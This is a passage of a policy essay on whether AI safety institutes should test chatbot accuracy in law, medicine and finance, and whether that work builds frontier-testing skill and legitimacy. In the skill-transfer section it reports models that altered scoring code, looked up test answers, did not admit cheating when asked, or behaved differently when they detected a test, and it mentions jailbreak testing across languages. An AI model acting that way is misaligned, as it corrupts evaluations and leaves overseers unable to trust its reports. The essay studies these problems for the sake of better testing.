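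Scores have risen since then. On 5 November, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a live ranking from the company that runs the test, had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Carbon scored 55.8% on 208 questions, compared with 43.8% for Opus 4.8. With that many questions the standard error is about 3.4 points, so Carbon's lead over the next four models means very little. One of them, Muse Spark 1.3 Max, scored 55.3% and cost 59 cents per question, against $8.74 for Carbon.

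Newer models aren't always better at this work. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes a similar pattern in research on citation checking, where hallucination rates didn't fall steadily with each model generation. A law firm that upgrades its model would need to repeat its tests on the new one.

Results also depend on the area of law. The best models passed 80% of health law questions, but the best score in family law was 45.5%. That figure is rough because there were only 22 family law questions, but family law also had the lowest average score across models.

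A pass rate of 56% is hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers would pass the same test. Lawyers who graded sample answers for Drozdov and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 83% of the individual points. In an earlier comparison by Vals AI, both legal and general AI tools were more accurate than lawyers at legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). That comparison used different questions and grading, so it doesn't show how lawyers would score on the newer test.

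Research questions are also easier than some other legal work. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has a test made up of full assignments. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that the best model at launch completed 14.2% of the tasks without missing a requirement. Hicks describes another Harvey study in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, a mistake that a citation checker can't catch.

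#### People without lawyers

Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, and just over 800 involve licensed lawyers. The errors most often came from chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

A judge can punish someone who cites an invented case in a court filing but has little power over the company whose chatbot invented it. Professional bodies can't do much either. In England and Wales, anyone may give general legal advice, and only certain activities, such as conducting a court case for someone else, require a licence. American states restrict legal practice more tightly, but it is less clear how those restrictions apply to a chatbot.

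Tests that lawyers write don't show how well a model serves people without legal training. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that these people often describe their problem in everyday words or start from a popular misconception, and a model may base its answer on that misconception. A tenant who could challenge her eviction might ask only how long she has to move out. If she follows the model's answer and leaves, no court will see the error.

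Courts already have enough authority over lawyers, and measurement is improving without an institute. Drozdov and colleagues estimate that making a test takes roughly four lawyer-hours per question, or about 1,650 hours in total, and a private company has already organised this work. A public test would still be useful as a check on companies that sell both AI tools and the tests of them. State courts are harder to cover because nobody collects their filings in one place, as the federal courts do with theirs. Collecting them would take money and cooperation from the courts more than expertise in AI.

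When people without lawyers ask chatbots legal questions, there are gaps both in the authority to set accuracy standards and in the measurement of accuracy. An institute could help with measurement by testing chatbots on the questions that tenants, parents and debtors actually ask.

### Finance: strong supervisors, little public evidence

Financial supervisors have more power over the users of AI than courts or device regulators do. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can demand a bank's records, fine it, and make it compensate customers. It sets no separate accuracy standard for AI but relies on general duties, such as the requirement since July 2023 that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank remains responsible if its chatbot misleads customers, even if another company supplied the model.

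The Reserve Bank of India supervises Indian banks in a similar way. A committee it appointed recommended in August 2025 that regulated firms adopt board-approved AI policies. About a fifth of the 612 firms the bank surveyed were using or developing AI. In Britain, 75% of the financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed in 2024 already used AI, and 46% only partly understood the AI they used.

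That second figure is two years old, but it suggests that the firms themselves are short of expertise. A supervisor can order a bank to explain its AI system, but the explanation won't be much use if the bank's own staff don't understand the system.

The Reserve Bank has since described AI as a new form of operational risk in its *Financial Stability Report*, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). Operational risk covers losses from failed systems, human mistakes and outside events, so it could include wrong answers to customers. The column focuses more on cyberattacks and dependence on a few AI companies. It cites the US export controls of June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended access to two of its models. Access returned less than two weeks later for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions.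 An Indian bank that relied on either model could have suddenly lost access to it, even if the model's answers were accurate.

Supervisors therefore use "reliability" in a broader sense than an AI evaluator would. They want to know whether a bank can keep running when a supplier fails, which requires a list of suppliers and a tested backup. An institute's accuracy test wouldn't provide either.

Public evidence on AI errors is weaker in finance than in medicine or law. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 537 questions written by financial experts, ranging from looking up a figure in company filings to building a financial model. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. Current models are much stronger, so that score is out of date. The test also concerns financial analysts' work, so a good score wouldn't show whether a bank's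 chatbot explains an overdraft charge correctly or a payment agent sends money to the right account.

Banks can measure many of those errors themselves because they have records of what the customer asked for, where the money went and who complained later. A supervisor can demand to see these records, but outside evaluators usually can't. Without them, an institute would have to invent test cases, and its estimate would probably be worse than the bank's.

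Personal advice is harder to check, because the customer may not discover for years that a pension recommendation was bad. In Britain, a firm needs authorisation to recommend particular investments as a business. Its customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone who follows a general chatbot's advice usually can't. As in medicine, a company can avoid much of this regulation by offering general information, even if users treat the answers as personal advice.

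Financial regulators have authority over banks, and Britain's FCA also has funding because it charges fees to the firms it regulates. But the sector lacks published measurements of accuracy, and some firms lack people who understand the systems they have bought. An institute could test the models that many banks share and train supervisors to question the results, but the supervisors would still have to collect the banks' own error records.

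India may give even the measurement work to bodies other than its AI safety institute. *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) proposes that national standards bodies write the technical benchmarks, while the institute supports the government's central AI group.

### General chatbots fall between the three

Someone who asks a general chatbot about a lump, an eviction notice or a pension gets little protection from medical, legal and financial regulators. Consumer-protection agencies can act against false advertising, and an injured user may be able to sue. But these remedies mostly come after the harm, and they don't specify how accurate a company's product has to be.

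Artificial Analysis, a private company, already measures part of the problem. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields that include health, law and business, and lets them respond "I don't know". The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. The rate would be 100% for a model that always guessed and zero for one that always responded "I don't know".

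In autumn 2026, the firm reported rates from 4% to 59% for four leading models. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed in 50% of cases, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for overall ability but guessed in 59% of cases, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). More capable models were therefore not reliably more cautious.

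These percentages aren't error rates, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess at. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon's net score is 54 and its rate of guessing is 11%. If c is the percentage it answers correctly, then

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

and c is about 59. The remaining figures below follow from the same relationship, with small differences due to rounding.

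| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. By this calculation, it guessed even more often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

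The test measures what models can recall, so a chatbot that searches may do much better. When Drozdov and colleagues removed Opus 4.8's search tools, its pass rate on legal research fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. The firm's figures are most relevant when a chatbot doesn't search or finds nothing useful.

How the three models compare depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, the net scores are fairly close, at 54 for Carbon, 48 for Opus and 46 for Fable. If a wrong answer about a medicine does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the scores fall to about 45, 13 and 2. Patients may take a wrong dose that is stated confidently, whereas they can ask a pharmacist if the answer is "I don't know".

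An institute could run this test on questions from patients or tenants and publish the results. Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer requires knowledge of the harm it could cause, which medicines regulators and doctors have and AI evaluators mostly don't. Those regulators would also need new legal powers to make any company's general chatbot meet the standard.

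## Does sector work build the ability to test frontier models?

An institute that tested chatbots on patients' or tenants' questions would also be practising how to test. If that practice made it better at catastrophic-risk testing, even supporters of a narrow remit would have a reason to accept some sector work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Good testing depends on general skills, such as statistics and the ability to spot a faulty test.
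2. Sector work exercises those skills well, because it offers plentiful data and known answers.
3. The skills carry over to catastrophic-risk testing.
4. Therefore, sector work strengthens catastrophic-risk testing.

*Skill transfer* is the degree to which work on sector reliability also improves an institute's catastrophic-risk testing. It depends partly on what the institute lacks. If the institute's evaluators already know statistics but include no microbiologist, a few months of testing medical chatbots won't help them much.

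### Skills that every test needs

Statistics is the clearest example of a general skill. A score describes a model's performance on one set of questions, but testers usually want to know its performance across the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the agency's guidance on the statistics of AI tests, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

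Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one k times. Let B be the variance that arises because some questions are harder than others, and W the variance that arises because the model answers the same question differently on different attempts. In the simplest case, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(W / (nk))

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose a chatbot averages 80% on 200 dosing questions, with a variance of 0.12 between questions (B) and 0.04 between repeated answers to the same question (W). If it answers each question once, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for its accuracy on these questions and 2.8 points for its accuracy on similar ones. Ten answers per question reduce those errors to 0.4 and 2.5 points, so repeats barely improve the estimate for other questions patients might ask. A team with only 40 hacking exercises would likewise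 learn little about performance on other exercises by repeating them.

NIST also shows that models can have the same average score on two tasks but behave differently on them. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, the models' results on any one question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On logic problems, the questions were closer in difficulty, but results on any one question varied more. If results on a dangerous task vary as they did on the logic problems, the average is less reassuring, because someone who keeps trying the same thing may eventually succeed.

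To separate these effects, NIST uses statistical models that jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. Several institutes applied a related method to hacking exercises in 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. But one part of the approach, generalized accuracy, fits weapons tests badly because it assumes the test questions come from a wider set of similar ones. For a dosing chatbot, that set is the questions patients ask, but an attacker will pick whichever questions get the system to help.

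Test software carries over more easily. UK AISI publishes Inspect, which gives a model tasks, handles errors and logs the results. Singapore has a similar toolkit called Moonshot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such software to independent evaluators, partly because custom code is more likely to contain mistakes. The parts are interchangeable, so a team can replace a set of questions about drug doses with a set of hacking exercises and keep much of the rest.

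When a second AI model marks the answers, testers need to check how far to trust it. The network advises having people mark a representative sample and comparing the results. Testers also have to decide what to reward. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's government, gives the example of a colonoscopy report. A summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if everything else is correct, but a grader that weights all facts equally would give it a good mark. Laboratory instructions can also fail because of one wrong step.

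Evaluators must also notice when a model gets a good score without doing the task. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the score no longer measures what it should. Evaluators have caught models changing the scoring code and looking up a bug's later fix in a project's records. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many test answers, performance fell by about 15%. NIST says CAISI has built software that searches the records of its past tests for cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had checked tried to cheat on hacking exercises and didn't reliably admit it when asked, according to CyberScoop.

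A legal research agent with web access could look up its test answers in the same way. A chatbot with no tools has far fewer opportunities to do so, so teams learn this skill from sector work mainly when they test agents.

Monitoring after release carries over least to testing frontier models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and on CAISSI workshops with about 200 outside experts. It divides monitoring into six kinds, including checks on whether a system still works as intended, is secure and follows the law. But some problems affect all six. For example, companies share too little about incidents, and logs can expose users' private information. Solving these problems for hospital chatbots would also help people who watch for misuse.

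But Rao and colleagues also found that monitoring is often specific to one use. A hospital might count how often pharmacists overrule its dosing chatbot to see whether the chatbot is getting worse. That count wouldn't help a developer find a customer who is planning an attack.

### What Singapore's pilot found

Sector work may not offer the plentiful data and known answers that the argument depends on. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency began a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The products included an airport chatbot, an assistant for detecting money laundering, and software that wrote emails for a bank's wealth managers. Most of the organisations worried about inaccuracy, but 13 of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

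Changi General Hospital uses AI to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up. It had more test material to start with than most because it had past patient records, though someone had to label them before they could be used for automated testing. The testing company Softserve compared the AI's final output with a medical specialist's version. It also checked separately whether the AI had extracted the right facts and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines. Together, the three checks let testers see which step went wrong.

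Sector work is good practice for testing agents, where a correct final result can hide a dangerous step. The shortage of data may even make it better preparation for weapons testing, which also lacks a ready-made set of questions. But the shortage also makes sector work slower and more expensive than the argument assumes.

The tests were small. Most companies used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total. With 300 cases and a measured error rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

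Experience also does not guarantee good statistics. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 10,000 prompts. But 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of revealing such a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. An institute that wants its staff to learn statistics from sector projects will need a statistician to check their work.

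In Singapore, private companies got most of the practice in testing. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency didn't ask to see the test results, because they wanted to learn how the companies designed and ran the tests. The foundation's *What's next?* describes plans to build the lessons into its open-source testing toolkit. Singapore also published a Starter Kit for testing AI applications, which covers hallucinations, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to attack.

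The Starter Kit provides some of the better evidence that methods from sector work carry over to frontier testing. The International Network's 2026 guidance refers evaluators to it for advice on choosing measures, running repeated trials and using AI graders. Institutes that specialise in frontier testing have therefore endorsed advice that Singapore wrote for everyday applications. But the Network's guidance omits much of catastrophic-risk testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), tests that need specialist expertise, and studies of human uplift. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents.

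### What the joint tests found

The network's joint tests offer another way to look for skill transfer, because many of the same institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents and hacking in less than a year. The first test, in November 2024, included hallucinations. Singapore then led an exercise on whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and gave them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

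Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. In several languages, a model would give a warning and then provide part of the harmful instructions. The institutes concluded that people still needed to check the AI grader, especially on answers like these.

In July 2025 the institutes tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain led the work on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes that came from the earlier language exercise, such as using two AI graders instead of one and asking human markers for fuller notes. Singapore also ran the fraud and privacy tests on Moonshot, the tool it had used for the language tests. Lessons and a tool from testing chatbots therefore carried over to agents, though fraud and privacy are still very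 different from biological weapons.

The two new graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on either one alone would probably have overestimated how safe the agents were.

The hacking tests show that testers can be right to check whether a token limit is too low and still be misled by the result of one check. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, although one model had used up its allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder set of exercises. UK AISI had warned that this July result might not hold for more capable models, and it has since found that some hacking exercises need ten million tokens or more, so a tester who had settled on 2.5 million would have set the limit too low for them. Testers should check the limit each time instead of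 relying on an earlier figure.

The institutes also found that faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed. Checking for such faults is a general skill, and testers would get similar practice from examining a legal or medical agent with a broken search tool.

It is harder to tell whether taking part made any institute more capable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff marked answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in the third, but no published record shows Kenya running a model in any exercise. The same is true of Canada, a much richer country, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain it.

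France and South Korea have no recorded model runs in the second exercise but ran some of their own in the third, which looks like growing ability. Japan ran its own tests in the second exercise, but UK AISI credits it with translating and checking in the third. Japan probably didn't become less skilled in five months, so these roles may mostly reflect how the institutes chose to divide the work. Adan and colleagues also could not tell whether Kenya's role was its own choice.

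### What does not carry over

Catastrophic-risk testing requires access to models as well as skill. UK AISI has "priority access to top models", which lets it test some of them before release. Sector testers usually examine a model later, as part of a finished product, and 16 of the 17 products in Singapore's pilot were already in use. Even an excellent team of medical testers would need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

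Sector work, such as a project on legal research, also wouldn't give testers the security clearances they need to use classified knowledge. Even CAISI leads only unclassified tests. Secrecy can also stop colleagues from learning from each other. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators withhold sensitive weapons and hacking data and details of successful jailbreaks. If an institute follows that advice strictly, its medical testers may never see the frontier testing that their experience was supposed to improve.

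Specialists' expertise doesn't carry over either, since a pharmacist who can mark dosing answers can't judge whether a virus would grow. But knowing how to work with specialists may carry over. The AI Verify Foundation found that people underestimate how much work they will need from experts, who have to choose the risks, label the data, check the automated graders and interpret the results. A team that had learned this at a hospital might plan a microbiologist's time more realistically.

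Sector work gives only partial practice in elicitation. Testers attacked the product in seven of Singapore's 17 cases, and one company tried thousands of times to make the airport's chatbot misbehave. This is useful preparation for testing safeguards, but less useful for finding out whether a model can complete a long attack on a network, a test that takes far more tools and computing.

The network's guidance suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to adjust the instructions and reporting results only on the rest, so that testers don't mistake a chance fit to particular tasks for real ability. A sector team can learn to do this, but it has little reason to spend months raising a score to a level no ordinary user would reach.

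The hardest problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Questions with known answers don't solve this, because a model can answer all of them correctly and still behave differently outside the test. Testers can look for signs that a model has detected a test, but the network considers it an open question how to measure detection that doesn't show in the model's output.

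Sector work could help institutes learn to test frontier models because hospitals and banks have records of real use to compare with test results. If a chatbot made dosing errors in 1% of test cases and 4% of real ones, either the test cases were too easy or the model was more careful when it recognised a test. Investigating the difference would be excellent practice. But the method works only for behaviour common enough to appear in the records, and nobody can compare how often a model helps to build weapons in tests and in real life.

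Evaluators could learn most of the skills that carry over from sector work to frontier testing in other ways. A new evaluator could learn statistics, logging, grading and some elicitation by running public hacking tests on models that anyone can download, as Australian and European staff did in the joint exercise. Training evaluators is therefore a weak reason for UK AISI to do sector work, since it has more than 100 technical staff and plenty of frontier work for them to learn on. It is a stronger reason for India's institute, which has other reasons to do sector work and could train its first evaluators at the same time.

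### Methods that move the other way

Some supporters of a narrow remit could reply that frontier testing also produces methods that hospitals and law firms can use later. For example, a bank can test its own chatbot with Inspect, which is software from a security institute. CAISI's methods for detecting cheating should also help anyone who tests a legal or financial agent. A hospital could use NIST's draft guidance on uplift to plan a study of whether patients make better decisions with a chatbot's help.

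A central testing service can also spare each profession from building its own. In July 2026 NIST started a programme in which experts supply test questions, NIST runs leading models on them, and the experts receive a comparison of the results. PYMNTS reports that the questions stay hidden from developers, so models can't learn the answers in training. A group of doctors could contribute dosing questions without hiring AI evaluators.

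These methods need additions before they suit a profession. Princeton University researchers argued in response to NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should be a main goal of testing. They drew on more than 500 test runs with 14 frontier models and used 12 reliability measures based on safety-critical engineering. The International Network now refers people who test agents to related work by Rabanser and colleagues, so reliability research is also influencing general testing advice.

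Published methods weaken the case for doing both kinds of work in one institute. UK AISI can read Singapore's Starter Kit without testing an airport chatbot, and a hospital can download Inspect without waiting for UK AISI to work on medicine. The argument that sector work builds testing ability therefore depends on what evaluators can learn only by doing the work, such as a sense of when a result looks too good.

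### How to measure skill transfer

An institute could measure whether sector work prepares staff for frontier testing by recording how many of its frontier evaluators began on sector projects, and how long they took to run a frontier test without help compared with people hired directly onto the frontier team. The comparison would be imperfect, because managers may move their best people to the frontier team.

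An institute could also track how much of the code and how many of the marking guides in its frontier tests came from sector projects. This reuse is easy to count, but the count can exaggerate its benefit. A thousand lines of logging code might save only an afternoon of work and be less useful than one good method for detecting cheating, which might prevent an invalid evaluation.

An institute could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning new recruits to spend three months testing either medical chatbots or how well publicly available models can hack. Both groups would then review the same frontier test, in which colleagues had hidden faults such as a model that cheats, a broken tool and an overly lenient grader. The institute could also give both groups a model that a developer had trained to conceal an ability, and see which group got the model to use it.

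With ten recruits in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. The network's members could pool their recruits to detect smaller differences. They would need to keep the hacking group for comparison, because three months of almost any testing will teach a beginner something.

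## Does work on everyday harms make an institute more legitimate?

Testing medical chatbots might help an institute survive even if its evaluators learned nothing about frontier models from it. Supporters of a broad remit often argue that an institute is more legitimate if it works on problems that people recognise. "Legitimate" can mean at least three things here.

*Public trust* means people believe the institute's results and think it works on their behalf. *Lasting political support* means a new government keeps the institute and its duties. *Independence* means the institute can publish a result a company dislikes without losing the access, money or staff it needs. An institute can have one of these without the others. A security agency that few people have heard of may keep its budget for decades, and a popular institute may still rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

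### Why sector work might help

People encounter AI's everyday errors far more often than catastrophic ones. In Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026), which covers 1,427 adults in Great Britain, 21% used AI tools for legal, financial or personal advice. In a separate British survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two-thirds of respondents had experienced harms such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes, according to ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025). Someone who has had a wrong answer about a medicine can see why a public body should count such answers. Frontier testers have a harder time explaining their value, because people never see an attack that testing helped to prevent.

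The argument about political support is that work on everyday harms wins an institute allies. Suppose every hospital in a country used an institute's test of drug-dosing advice to choose its chatbots. A minister who wanted to close the institute would face objections from hospital managers, doctors and patients' groups. A test of whether AI can help build weapons is used mainly by a few developers and security officials, who may value it highly but can't easily campaign for it in public.

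An institute could also gain credibility from its allies. DSIT (2026), the British department responsible for UK AISI, surveyed 30,698 adults and asked how much they trusted various sources to be accurate about science and technology. Among respondents, 75% had at least a fair amount of trust in health charities and 75% in university scientists, but only 38% had that much trust in ministers and MPs. If an institute and a cancer charity jointly published a test of medical advice, it might convince people who would ignore a government report.

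Sector work also makes it easier for an institute to be independent of developers. It can often test legal and medical tools by buying a subscription, since many are already on sale, but it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Outsiders can also check its published results. If it reports that a chatbot gets 5% of doses wrong, a university can repeat the test and a hospital can compare the figure with its own records, whereas almost nobody can repeat a secret weapons test. A good record on doses would suggest that an institute is careful and honest, but it would be weaker evidence that the institute is good at testing models for weapons risks, which takes different specialists.

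### What critics of the British institute argued

*Safety first?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, May 2024) argued that the British institute, then six months old, should work with sector regulators on testing AI products in particular settings. It drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations or on safety in fields such as pharmaceuticals.

Their main reason was that nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without knowing who will use it and for what, just as a medicines regulator judges a drug by what it does for patients with a particular disease. They also pointed out that a company can train its model on the test questions or choose the tests that make it look good. Small changes to a product can also override a model's safety features, so an institute might approve one version while the public uses another.

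Even on the Ada Lovelace Institute's account, sector work would not make the AI safety institute independent without new laws. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current methods served companies better than they served regulators or the public, because companies prefer to test performance and risks to their own reputation. The safety institute also depended on voluntary access. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing new drugs against the manufacturer's own standards. It wanted Parliament to give the safety institute and regulators powers to demand access and block unsafe releases, possibly with a levy on industry to cover the cost.

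Access has improved since then. AISI now describes having "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but the companies still provide it voluntarily.

The critics objected again in February 2025, when ministers renamed the institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that neglecting risks like bias could turn public opinion against AI. UKAuthority reported that he accepted national security as an essential duty of government, but said it was still necessary to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if government stopped asking what data companies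 train their models on, the largest internet platforms would decide for themselves.

Birtwistle and Dudfield were defending work on bias and social effects, and neither asked for a test of legal citations or drug doses. Their objections support a broad remit but don't show that accuracy should be added next.

Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worried instead that "superficial scrutiny" could clear military AI systems before they were ready. She noted that the renamed institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and welcomed the prospect of tests on AI for military use, but she wanted evaluation that was "insulated from industry partnerships". Testing medical chatbots is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that demand.

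Khlaaf had some reason for concern. The UK government announced the institute's new name on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. A government can seek a company's investment and still test its models honestly, but many people doubt that it will. TechRound reported that in a late-2025 poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with technology companies before the public interest.

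### Which AI risks people want governments to address

Polls can support either remit, depending on the question. Between November 2025 and March 2026, DSIT asked people to choose any number of risks from a list. The most common choice was that information may not be accurate (74%), ahead of privacy and security (69%) and job losses (63%). In Verian's poll, 61% were very or fairly concerned about "the accuracy of AI-generated results", and 72% about AI "replacing human judgment in critical decisions". Third Way, an American think tank, likewise found that voters were far more concerned about immediate, practical risks than about abstract threats.

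In June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked 3,510 adults how AI could harm their own lives (ONS, 2026). The most common answer was difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), followed by the use of personal data without consent (77%) and a higher chance of cybercrime (63%). UK AISI already covers cybercrime, so its narrow remit is closer to daily life than critics sometimes imply.

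Polls also find that people worry about severe dangers. AIPI, an American advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). After reading an argument on each side, 59% supported government testing of advanced models for "national security risks", such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and 23% opposed it. A larger share, 84%, agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it. But that question combined two claims and gave no argument against either, so 59% is probably a better guide to how firm the support is.

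In Australia, 77% of people rated the use of AI to attack Australians and their businesses as a major or moderate threat, the highest share for any of 15 threats (Startup Daily, 2025). The survey came from a national security college, and the other leading threats included foreign interference and a severe economic crisis. The results show how people rate AI attacks against other national dangers, but provide little evidence of how they would rate them against bad medical advice.

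Experts don't agree either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Over-reliance and unsafe use, probably the category closest to a patient trusting a wrong answer, ranked eighth out of 24. It ranked only twentieth for severity, which only specialists in each risk rated.

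None of these polls asked people how an institute should use ten available evaluators. Choosing a risk from a list doesn't require respondents to give anything up, and someone who worries about inaccurate answers may want the medicines regulator to deal with them. A more useful poll would describe the institute's budget and what existing regulators do, then ask people to divide the evaluators' time.

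The public is much clearer about who should do the checking. In the survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, more than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety (Computer Weekly, *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 American adults supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Only 23% of 933 Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety (Noetel, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 2026). An institute that wants public trust might therefore gain more by showing its independence from the companies than by adding medicine to its remit.

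Work on everyday harms would also have to get people's attention. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The government had announced the institute three months before the report came out, so awareness may have grown since. But most people couldn't name the body that tests their car or their medicines either, and any trust they have in it comes indirectly, through doctors, journalists and the lack of scandals.

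### The case for staying narrow

When Kyle narrowed the British institute's remit, he wrote that the change would bring it "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no poll. In a later survey by his old department, 71% agreed that legislation was needed to reduce bias in AI, not far below the 80% who wanted legislation to make AI safer. This suggests that the public wants someone in government to deal with bias. Kyle could still be right about the institute, because he had promised that other programmes would do this work, and people may not care which office does it.

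A more serious argument for a narrow remit is that a broad one draws an institute into political disputes. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* noted that, for some people, "AI safety" had come to include ideas such as emotional harm, which it called "a highly partisan issue". The new British remit instead covered harms with a clear perpetrator. No party favours biological weapons, but an institute that tests for bias has to decide which differences between groups are unfair, and one that tests for misinformation has to decide who is right in some political arguments.

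Accuracy is less politically contentious than bias, since parties don't disagree about the maximum dose of paracetamol. But a realistic set of medical questions would include some about vaccines, a legal set would include some about abortion, and someone has to decide which answers are correct. An institute could take those answers from the medicines regulator or the courts, so that any dispute would be with those bodies. It could also leave out the contested questions, but then it wouldn't test advice that many people want.

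An institute may also earn trust by doing one hard thing well. Some AI companies told ICFG, a European think tank, that they chose to work with UK AISI because it did the best work, rather than because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, and the companies might have other reasons to prefer one tester to another. At a parliamentary committee in November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out parts of the institute's letter on frontier risks, according to a transcript published by the MP Byrne. This is better evidence, because quoting the letter in public suggests that he trusts the institute's judgement on the subject it knows best.

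### What happened to the American and British institutes

Broad early aims did not protect either institute from a government with different priorities. The American institute's first mandate included privacy and workforce skills, and the Trump administration dropped both within five months of taking office. Carvao (2025) described the result as a continued commitment to standards, but with the emphasis shifted from safety to "secure innovation". The British government removed bias from its institute's remit in the same year.

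Britain's Alan Turing Institute had an even broader remit. It opened in 2015 to work on AI in health, environmental sustainability and defence, but in 2025 Kyle told it to concentrate on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. Its work on health did not prevent that instruction. But the Turing had other problems too, and the Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones objected to using the defence focus as cover for "broader institutional failure".

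The British record partly supports broad remits. UK AISI kept its original aims when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, but lost some of them under Labour seven months later.

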